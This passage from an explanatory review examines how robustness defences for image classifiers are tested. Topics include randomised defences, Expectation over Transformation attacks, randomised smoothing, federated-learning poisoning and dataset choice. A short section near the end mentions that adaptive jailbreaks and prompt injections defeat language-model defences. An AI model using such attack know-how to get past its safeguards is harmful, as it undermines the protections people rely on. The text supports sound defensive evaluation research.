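Carlini and Wagner attribute the large increase on CIFAR-10 to how poorly adversarial examples transfer between networks there. Fooling many random versions of a network is much like fooling a separately trained network, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distortion. On MNIST, their attack on an undefended network needed a mean distortion of 5.1 to transfer, only 2.5 times the usual 2.05. This difference may also explain why the detector caught more of the unadapted attacks on CIFAR-10.

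### Relative and absolute distortion

The table compares the two datasets both ways. The last two rows show the L2 distortion divided by the square root of the number of values in an image, which gives the typical change to each value.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L2 distortion, no defence | 2.05 | about 0.22 |
| Mean L2 distortion, dropout detector | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Increase | 1.8 times | about 5 times |
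| Typical change per value, no defence (0-to-255 scale) | 19 | 1 |
| Typical change per value, with detector (0-to-255 scale) | 34 | 5 |

The 0.22 is inferred from the factor of five. In another test, Carlini and Wagner measured an undefended distortion of 0.169 on CIFAR-10, which would make the increase a factor of 6.5.

The detector works far better on photographs when judged by relative distortion, but better on digits when judged by absolute distortion. The changes to the digits are almost noticeable, while the altered photographs still look the same as the originals. The two measures give different results because an undefended CIFAR-10 network is so easy to fool that even five times the distortion needed to fool it is invisible.

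Relative distortion is useful for comparing defences on one dataset because it shows how much harder each one makes the attack, but it doesn't show whether a defence is good enough. If the attacker must keep the changes invisible, the detector fails on CIFAR-10. If the limit is instead an L2 change of 0.5, the detector looks very effective, because the average attack is within the limit without the detector and exceeds it with the detector.

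### Averaging an attack over the random choices

Carlini and Wagner's second attack is an early example of a general technique called Expectation over Transformation. The attacker averages the gradient over m random choices. In PGD, each step becomes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( (1/m) Σ ∇ₓ L(f_j(xᵗ), y) ) ), summed over j from 1 to m,

where f_j is the defended network with its j-th random choice. With k steps, the attack needs k × m gradient computations.

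A test of a random defence needs enough random draws to be reliable. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends judging the defence by its average output, which is fixed for a given image even though each run is random. Attackers typically average about 10 to 30 draws. With too few, an attack may fail because its gradients are noisy, or seem to succeed because of one lucky draw.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether attackers needed to average over random draws. They repeated earlier attacks on randomised defences for photographs, but used one draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

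| Defence | Gradient computations with averaging | Success rate | Gradient computations without averaging | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| The Odds are Odd | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The attack steps already do some averaging, because each one is computed with a new random choice and the errors partly cancel. Ordinary PGD succeeded on every ImageNet photograph with 50 gradient computations at a budget of 8/255, even when each photograph was rotated by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction.

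Averaging gradients over several random draws helps the attacker when the defence is more random. On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues attacked a network that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each pixel value, trying to make it predict a chosen wrong class. With 1,000 gradient computations, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged over ten draws of the noise per step and 34.8% when it used one.

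Barrage of Random Transforms is more complicated, with 25 kinds of distortion whose settings are also random. Another team broke it three years after it was published. Its complexity had made it harder to test but had not made it secure.

### Does random noise help photographs more?

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested one randomised defence on three datasets. They added a random number between −δ and δ to each pixel value, choosing δ separately for each dataset, then applied feature squeezing, which rounds or smooths the image. They used up to 11 kinds of attack to make adversarial examples for the undefended network, and tested the defence on those examples. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with squeezing alone to the result with squeezing and noise.

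| Dataset and squeezing method | Largest noise, δ | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 1 bit | 0.2 | 62.7% → 61.0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 5 bits | 0.05 | 20.6% → 49.2% | 94.6% → 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 4 bits | 0.05 | 44.8% → 48.9% | 93.1% → 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, median filter | 0.05 | 77.3% → 78.4% | 89.3% → 86.8% |
| ImageNet, rounded to 5 bits | 0.1 | 30.6% → 68.0% | 69.4% → 63.0% |
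| ImageNet, median filter | 0.1 | 68.1% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 57.0% |

Adding noise made the defence slightly worse on MNIST and much better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 5-bit rounding. But rounding alone had done little on those two datasets. On ImageNet, noise without rounding gave 67.8%, so the rounding contributed almost nothing. With a median filter, which was already fairly effective, adding noise helped by one point on CIFAR-10 and hurt by almost two on ImageNet. The apparent advantage for photographs therefore depends partly on how well the squeezing worked without noise.

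None of these attacks took the defence into account. Sharad and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on ImageNet, where they beat all three random defences in the study, although noise slowed them down. Against rounding alone, the attack reached 80% confidence in the wrong class in fewer than 20 steps. With noise added before rounding, the attack needed about 45 steps to reach 60% confidence at δ = 0.1, and about 140 at δ = 0.2. The researchers suggest that this delay could be enough protection if an attacker has very little time.

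A defender can also add the noise to the network's weights. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi did this in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They made adversarial examples for the original network and tested them on the noisy copy. Against the weakest version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the noise raised accuracy by up to 66.3 points on MNIST and 69.7 on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of clean accuracy on either dataset.

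The nearly equal gains suggest that randomised defences don't always help more on photographs. The gains also depend on the attack's strength, since a single noisy network did no better than the original when Zhou and colleagues made the attack aim for a larger lead for the wrong class. The weakest version of the attack moves an image only just across the boundary between two classes, so even a small random change to the network can undo the attack. In Mahmood and colleagues' black-box comparison, Barrage of Random Transforms even helped more on the simpler dataset.

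### Networks that learn to ignore the noise

Random changes also cause mistakes on clean images, so defenders usually train the network on randomly altered images. Gao and colleagues proved, for a simple example, that this training removes some of the protection.

In their example, each input is a single number x drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so it shifts the inputs as well as spreading them out. The table applies their formulas with σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5.

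| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, with retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retraining and a majority vote over many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which improves when the defence adds noise. But noise lowers robust accuracy over all inputs, because the network makes more mistakes before the attack begins. Retraining corrects the shift, and a majority vote over many runs cancels the remaining noise, so the classifier then behaves as if it had no defence.

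Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They applied up to six of the distortions from Barrage of Random Transforms. Training on distorted images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. Adding noise also became a weaker defence after training on noisy images.

They did not test digits, but the trade-off may explain Sharad and colleagues' result on MNIST. Rounding removes nearly all the added noise from a digit, so the network behaves almost as if no noise had been added. On CIFAR-10, the noise still reaches the network and disrupts attacks not adapted to the defence, but it also causes more mistakes on clean photographs.

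### What happens if the attacker keeps trying?

Randomness can also help an attacker who resubmits the same image, as with the diffusion purifiers. If the network is right with probability p on each independent attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability p^N. Resubmitting gains nothing without randomness. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a defence that adds noise to 100 copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that reused the same noise every time. The random version was less accurate against an attacker who needed only one success, and its accuracy fell further as the attempts increased.

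Resubmitting an image is most likely to fool the network when the image is near the boundary between two classes. Suppose the network labels 70% of an image's noisy copies correctly and gives the rest one wrong label. A vote of 100 copies will almost never be wrong. If the network labels only 55% correctly, the vote will be wrong about 13% of the time, and an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Resubmitting should therefore work more often on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST if more of the photographs are near a boundary.

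Lucas and colleagues then used PGD to attack randomised defences and versions of them with fixed noise. With five or more noisy copies per vote, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust. They conclude that the protection comes from combining predictions for many nearby points, not from unpredictability. A defence that uses an energy model to clean up a noisy image before classifying it also did almost as well with fixed noise as with random noise.

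Fixing the noise made more difference for DiffPure, the diffusion purifier. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two patterns used in turn. Three patterns matched fresh noise. But three known patterns shouldn't be hard for an attacker to plan for, so the attack was probably handling changing noise badly. Kassis and colleagues' more thorough attack later removed most of that robustness.

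Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a randomised defence also test a version without randomness. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason to include it.

### Adding noise to the answers

Random noise is most useful against an attacker who can't see inside the network. Such an attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one pixel by a small step h and dividing the difference in loss by 2h. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) add random noise to the class probabilities the network returns. With h = 0.0001, random errors of about 0.01 in each loss would produce an error of about 70 in the estimated gradient. At the highest noise level they tested on ImageNet, the success rates of three such attacks fell from 69%, 100% and 92% to 0%, 1% and 6%.

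An attacker can again average out the noise by repeating queries, but reducing the error by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many queries. Park and colleagues found that one version of the attack could overcome the noise this way on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. White-box attackers needed to average only a few samples.

They also tried adding noise to the network's outputs only during training. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network scored 88.07% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss, but 0.0% when PGD used the Carlini-Wagner loss. An adversarially trained network scored 48.0% and 48.6% under the same two attacks. The noise had masked the gradients that the first attack relied on, without making the network robust.

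### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, uses noise to prove that an image is safe from small changes. It makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and returns the class that wins the most votes. If the top class wins with probability p, no change with an L2 size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

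can alter the answer. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to derive for a flat boundary between two classes, at distance d from the image. A noisy copy of the image falls on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p). An attacker has to move the image by at least d before half the noisy copies fall on the other side. For a given p, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

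With noise of σ = 0.5, an easy image with p = 0.99 has a certified radius of 1.16, more than four times the 0.26 radius of a hard image with p = 0.70. At p = 0.5 or below, the formula gives no guarantee.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates a lower limit from a finite number of copies. If all 100 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If all 100,000 get the same label, the radius rises to about 1.9. The number of copies therefore limits the radius, even for an easy digit.

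An image has a certified radius above r if and only if the network labels it correctly with p above Φ(r/σ). The table lists values of this threshold.

| Certified radius (L2) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | over 99.9999% | 99.87% | 93.3% |

More noise (a larger σ) makes a given radius easier to certify if p stays the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p. The best σ is therefore larger for images that tolerate more noise.

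Lucas and colleagues' fixed-noise version loses the guarantee, because an attacker who knows the noise can design a change for those particular copies.

### How much noise can digits and photographs tolerate?

In Sharad and colleagues' tests, noise of up to 0.2 per pixel lowered clean accuracy by only 0.02 points on MNIST with rounding, while noise of up to 0.05 lowered it by 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 with 5-bit rounding. The comparison is rough, because they had not trained the networks on noisy images and rounding gave the digits an extra advantage. Even so, digits should tolerate more noise than photographs, because their strokes contrast strongly with the background and photographs depend on finer shades.

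Larger photographs may tolerate more noise than small ones. Noise of up to 0.1, twice the CIFAR-10 level, lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 5.7 points without squeezing. This may be partly because a network can combine neighbouring pixels. Shrinking a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 averages 49 pixels into one, which makes independent noise seven times smaller but leaves large shapes visible. CIFAR-10 results may therefore understate how well smoothing works on larger photographs.

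The radius is usually larger on digits, but it can be larger on photographs relative to the distortion needed to fool an undefended network. On MNIST, a radius of 1.16 is a little over half the mean distortion of 2.05 that Carlini and Wagner needed. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.26 is slightly more than the 0.22 they needed. The dropout detector shows the same pattern.

The comparison also depends on the norm. The certified L2 radius would have to be 8.4 on MNIST and 1.74 on CIFAR-10 to cover every change the usual L∞ budgets allow. With σ = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 radius requires a p of about 99.97%, which is possible but very hard to reach. On MNIST, even if all of 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, σ would have to be about 2.2, more than twice the full range from black to white. So randomised smoothing is a poor way to certify MNIST at its usual L∞ budget, even though digits tolerate noise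 well and rounding makes L∞ attacks on them difficult.

A certificate also doesn't cover changes larger than its radius, and some of these are still hard to see. Sharad and colleagues describe an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that makes such changes. The altered image looks the same as the original, but the defended network gives it a wrong label and a certificate of robustness.

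## How should a dataset be chosen to support a security claim?

If an attack breaks a defence on MNIST, the defence will usually fail on photographs too. Surviving attacks on MNIST is much weaker evidence that a defence works on photographs, because blank borders, near-binary pixels and other features of digit images can help the defender. Good test data therefore include the hardest images the security claim covers, and some images without any feature the defence may depend on.

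Easy test data have also misled researchers who study poisoned training, malware and language models. Unless noted otherwise, the attacks in this section change the input image, not the stored weights.

### How much is one test result worth?

A test is informative if good defences pass it and bad ones fail. In an invented example, 20 of 100 new defences protect photographs. On MNIST, 19 of those 20 survive the attack, but so do 48 of the 80 that don't work on photographs. That means 19 of the 67 survivors (28%) work on photographs, compared with one of the 33 that fail on MNIST (3%).

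The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | works) / P(pass | does not work).

In the example, passing on MNIST multiplies the odds that a defence works by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, while failing divides them by 8. If only 10% of the useless defences could pass a test on CIFAR-10, passing that test would multiply the odds by 9.5, and 70% of the defences that passed would work. A weak attack, like an easy dataset, makes a pass less informative because more useless defences pass.

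The choice of dataset also depends on how broadly the claim is worded. A successful attack on one defended digit classifier disproves the claim that the defence protects all image classifiers, but it is only indirect evidence against the claim that the defence protects classifiers of photographs.

### Can a method fail on digits but help on photographs?

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested digit classifiers on images altered in ways that no attacker had designed. They started with 31 alterations, such as noise, blur, fog, rotation and scribbled lines, and kept 15 that leave the digit readable, could plausibly occur in practice and cause different kinds of error. The table shows accuracy for three of the classifiers they tested.

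| Test digits | Ordinary network | Adversarial training with PGD | Analysis by synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Brightened | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| Inverted stripe down the middle | 91.5% | 62.5% | 24.4% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 62.8% |
| Average of all 15 alterations | 91.2% | 80.1% | 82.5% |

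On MNIST-C, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. But Mu and Gilmer note that adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a similar collection of altered photographs. A researcher who tested adversarial training only on MNIST-C would therefore have rejected a method that helps on photographs.

Mu and Gilmer attribute the poor result on digits to the pixel thresholds that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn. Brightening or fog can push a whole background across these thresholds. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks also had different designs, which may explain part of the difference.

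They also compared each network with the ordinary one by how much each alteration raised its error rate. For network f, ordinary network b and alteration c, the score is

(error of f on c − error of f on unaltered digits) / (error of b on c − error of b on unaltered digits).

The three adversarially trained networks had average scores between 449% and 579% over the 15 alterations, compared with 100% for the ordinary network. These scores exaggerate the harm because brightening lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 1.9 points, and dividing by that small number produced a huge ratio. That ratio accounts for more than half of the 579%.

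MNIST-C doesn't involve an attacker, so it doesn't show an attack breaking a defence on digits but not on photographs. Some defences have looked better on photographs under attack. The dropout detector caught more of the standard attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and The Odds are Odd helped more on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST in Mahmood and colleagues' black-box tests. But adaptive attacks fooled both defences on CIFAR-10 too.

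Randomised smoothing is closer to an exception. It can't practically certify digits at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, but certification is at least feasible at the much smaller CIFAR-10 budget. A network can also be too small to benefit from a method, as Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks were. Before rejecting a method because it failed on MNIST, researchers should check whether the budget or an undersized network caused the failure.

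### What the published guidelines recommend

Carlini and Wagner advised researchers in 2017 to test on more than MNIST because defences tested only on MNIST had performed poorly when they tried them on CIFAR-10. Some could not produce an accurate classifier, some could not detect even FGSM attacks, and others were weaker than the rest of the defences in the study. Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test at the time, but thought better defences might need harder data such as ImageNet. They also asked for each detector's detection rate at 1% false alarms. A fixed false-alarm rate makes results on two datasets easier to compare, because a detector can always catch more attacks by rejecting more clean images.

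Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence only on the largest dataset for which its inventors had claimed security. They point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. One successful attack on that dataset disproves the published claim. This saves work for researchers trying to break defences, but it doesn't show how much protection remains on smaller datasets.

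The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues does not name an image dataset that every defence should face, but several of its checks depend on the data:

- The perturbation budget needs a justification for each dataset. People can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable.
- Some claims are impossible for a given dataset. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar digit of another class is less than 9, so no defence can require a larger median distortion than that.
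- The attack must run for long enough. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually stop improving in under 1,000 steps, but other datasets may need more or fewer. If doubling the steps produces more successes, the attack was too short.

Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers who propose a defence to state whether it works only on images. Sound recordings are a natural second test because, like images, they consist of many nearly continuous values. A defence claimed to improve robustness in general should also be tested on rotated, noisy and naturally corrupted images, without training on those alterations. Mu and Gilmer's experiments support excluding them from training. Training on any one alteration restored nearly full accuracy on it, but training on all the alterations except one raised average accuracy on the omitted one only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

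The dataset that researchers choose when they propose a defence matters more because others rarely re-test the defence. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated existing ones. They also warned against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

### What MNIST is still good for

MNIST is useful early in a project, when researchers want to try many ideas quickly. Mu and Gilmer give this as a reason for making an altered version of MNIST. Eykholt and colleagues trained a network with rounded inputs to 80% robust accuracy in less than three minutes, so a researcher could compare dozens of variations in an afternoon.

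Small images also allow exact checks of some defences, such as Chen and colleagues' proofs for rounded digits. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to failed attacks as evidence where both are available, but they point out that a proof covers only the particular images checked. A certificate for the 10,000 MNIST test digits therefore does not cover a new handwritten digit, let alone a photograph.

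Testing on MNIST can expose a useless defence before anyone spends time testing it on photographs. Using only MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues showed that Bafna and colleagues' compression defence added no protection. The test still has to be thorough, because some defences, such as clean logit pairing, are harder to break on MNIST.

Some faults in a defence can also show up on very easy images but not on photographs. Aegis, which defends against flipped bits in the stored weights, spreads its answers fairly evenly over its exits on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. MNIST is therefore the more demanding test in this respect, and the skew matters to anyone who plans to use Aegis on easy images.

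### Simple data and poisoned training

Easy datasets have also made defences for federated learning look stronger than they are. In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. Each client computes an update to the model's weights from its own data, and a central server combines the updates. In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls some of the clients and sends false updates during training to damage the model.

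*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About 30% used MNIST and, according to the abstract, no other dataset. About 40% relied on simple attacks, and about half gave every client a similar mix of data.

They then ran their own tests of three of the defences. One, the trimmed mean, sorts the clients' proposed changes to each weight, discards the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, it discards 20 values from each end and averages the middle 60. When a fifth of the clients attacked, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

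How the clients train also matters. In the original study of another defence, FedRecover, the same attack cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues used a training method that needs far fewer rounds, accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. They explain that faster training leaves the attacker less time to do damage.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It identified every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without a false alarm, but missed every one on FEMNIST. FEMNIST's images come from 3,400 people, and each client holds one person's writing. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates therefore differ more from one another, which makes a false update harder to notice. Like MNIST, FEMNIST consists of greyscale images of handwriting, so a lack of colour or photographic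 detail can't explain the failure.

FEMNIST also has 62 classes instead of ten, so it differs from MNIST in more than one way. A more controlled experiment used the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST and changed only how the images were divided among the clients. Going from the most even split to the most uneven lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% under attack. To test this kind of defence, researchers need to vary how much the clients' data differ, as well as the images.

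Unrealistic tests can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from about 300,000 users of the website Stack Overflow. An attacker would have to take over about 60,000 devices to control a fifth of the clients. When the attacker controlled less than 2% of the clients, the attack had no effect, even though the server simply averaged the updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) also finds that tests under idealised conditions often overstate the risk of poisoning.

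### Easy data in other security research

Researchers who use machine learning to detect malware and network attacks have had similar problems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper made at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. In 73%, the researchers used information in development that would not be available in practice, such as results on the test data. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems.

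Like the detector that relied on MNIST's blank border, DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, relied partly on a feature of how its data was collected, namely which store an app came from. Arp and colleagues trained it on harmless apps from the Google Play store and malware from Chinese app stores. It found 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malware by ten to one. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless.

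In another example, the test data were too easy. Kitsune is a detector that calculates 115 features of each packet of network traffic and feeds them to a group of neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counted the packets in each ten-second window and raised an alarm when the count was unusual. On a recording of a spreading computer infection, the rule found 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune found 88.2%, both with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The infection was so easy to spot in this recording that detecting it could not show the value of a complicated method.

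Running a trivial method on the same data is therefore a quick way to check whether a dataset is too easy. On MNIST, that method could be rounding, which alone gave 74.6% robust accuracy in Eykholt and colleagues' PGD tests. A score no higher than that is little evidence for a more complicated defence.

Arp and colleagues also show how to measure a method's dependence on a suspicious feature. Programs that identify who wrote a piece of code had been tested on competition entries, and many competitors paste their own template into every entry. Removing the unused code from the test entries lowered accuracy by 48%. After retraining without that code, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below its original level. The programs had relied on the templates, but could learn to do almost as well without them. A researcher could test an image defence the same way, first altering only the test images and then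 also retraining the network on altered images.

Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers for their prominent use of machine learning, so the percentages may not apply to security research as a whole. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading their list of mistakes before designing an experiment.

### Fixed prompts and language models

The test dataset for a language model is often a fixed list of prompts. A defence that blocks every known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) has passed the equivalent of a standard attack, but an attacker can still write new prompts designed to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. *Chasing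 Shadows* (2025) examines common mistakes in research on language model security and offers guidelines for avoiding them.

Researchers have also questioned whether safety benchmarks measure safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents and found that always answering "unsafe" beat five of the tested models on one, R-Judge. The common F1 score can hide this because it gives no credit for recognising safe cases. If half the cases are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.67 out of 1. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that a benchmark on which almost every current model does well may not distinguish between them, though it may still work for weaker models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, identifies safety benchmarks that do not fully measure the concepts they claim to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026)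 cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to account for chance when comparing results.

### A worked example: digits on scanned forms

Suppose a company wants to use rounding to protect a network that reads handwritten digits on scanned forms. It first needs a claim that someone could disprove, such as at least 60% robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the network and the rounding step and may change each pixel by up to 0.3. It also has to say which forms the claim covers, since clean office scans are easier to protect than phone photographs taken in poor light. Protection against flipped bits in the stored weights needs a separate claim and test.

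The company then lists the image properties that rounding relies on. If the scans show white ink on black, as MNIST does, the background has to be close to black. The strokes should have few grey pixels at their edges, and people must be able to recognise each class by its shape alone. The defence could fail if poor lighting raises the background from 0 to 0.25, because an attacker can then raise any background pixel to 0.55, which rounds to white.

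For each property, the company needs test images that have it and others that don't. It can start with MNIST, then make one copy with a lighter background and another with smoothed strokes, as Ding and colleagues did. If protection disappears on only one copy, the property changed in that copy is probably the cause. Fashion-MNIST can test whether shape alone is enough, but the result is harder to interpret because clothing differs from digits in several ways.

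Changing one property at a time can miss problems that arise only in combination. A background of 0.15 is safe because the attacker can raise it only to 0.45, which is below the cutoff. Blurring that adds 0.1 to a black pixel is also safe, because the attacker can then reach only 0.4. Together they raise the pixel to 0.25, and the attacker can push it to 0.55, past the cutoff. The company should also test the combinations it expects to meet in practice.

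The same approach suits other defences, although the important property may have little to do with pixel values.

| Defence | Type of attack | Property it relies on | Test data that vary the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA detector | Altered images | Blank borders | CIFAR-10 with and without an added black border |
| Generative classifier | Altered images | Labels that predict most of the pixels | Digits on black and on photographic backgrounds |
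| Randomised smoothing | Altered images | Images that stay recognisable under noise | The same photographs at several sizes |
| Aegis | Flipped bits in stored weights | Images of varied difficulty | All of CIFAR-10, and only its easiest images |
| FLDetector | Poisoned training updates | Clients with similar data | The same images, shared evenly and unevenly |

On each dataset, the company should tune an adaptive attack until adding steps and restarts no longer improves it, and also run the attack on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one for comparison. If rounding fails on the original MNIST digits, testing it on harder data has little point. If it fails only on the lighter background, the company can still claim protection for clean scans. To extend the claim to photographs, the company would have to test on CIFAR-10, where rounding to two levels is already known to work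 badly.

The number of images matters too. With 1,000 test digits and a robust accuracy near 60%, the margin of error is about three points either way, so a measured 61% would not be enough to support the claim.

The company's engineers should set aside real forms from its own scanners for the final test, and not look at them while designing the defence. Arp and colleagues recommend separating test data early so that it does not influence the design. They also recommend adding recent data to well-known datasets, because researchers already know so much about these datasets that they can unintentionally fit a new method to the test data.
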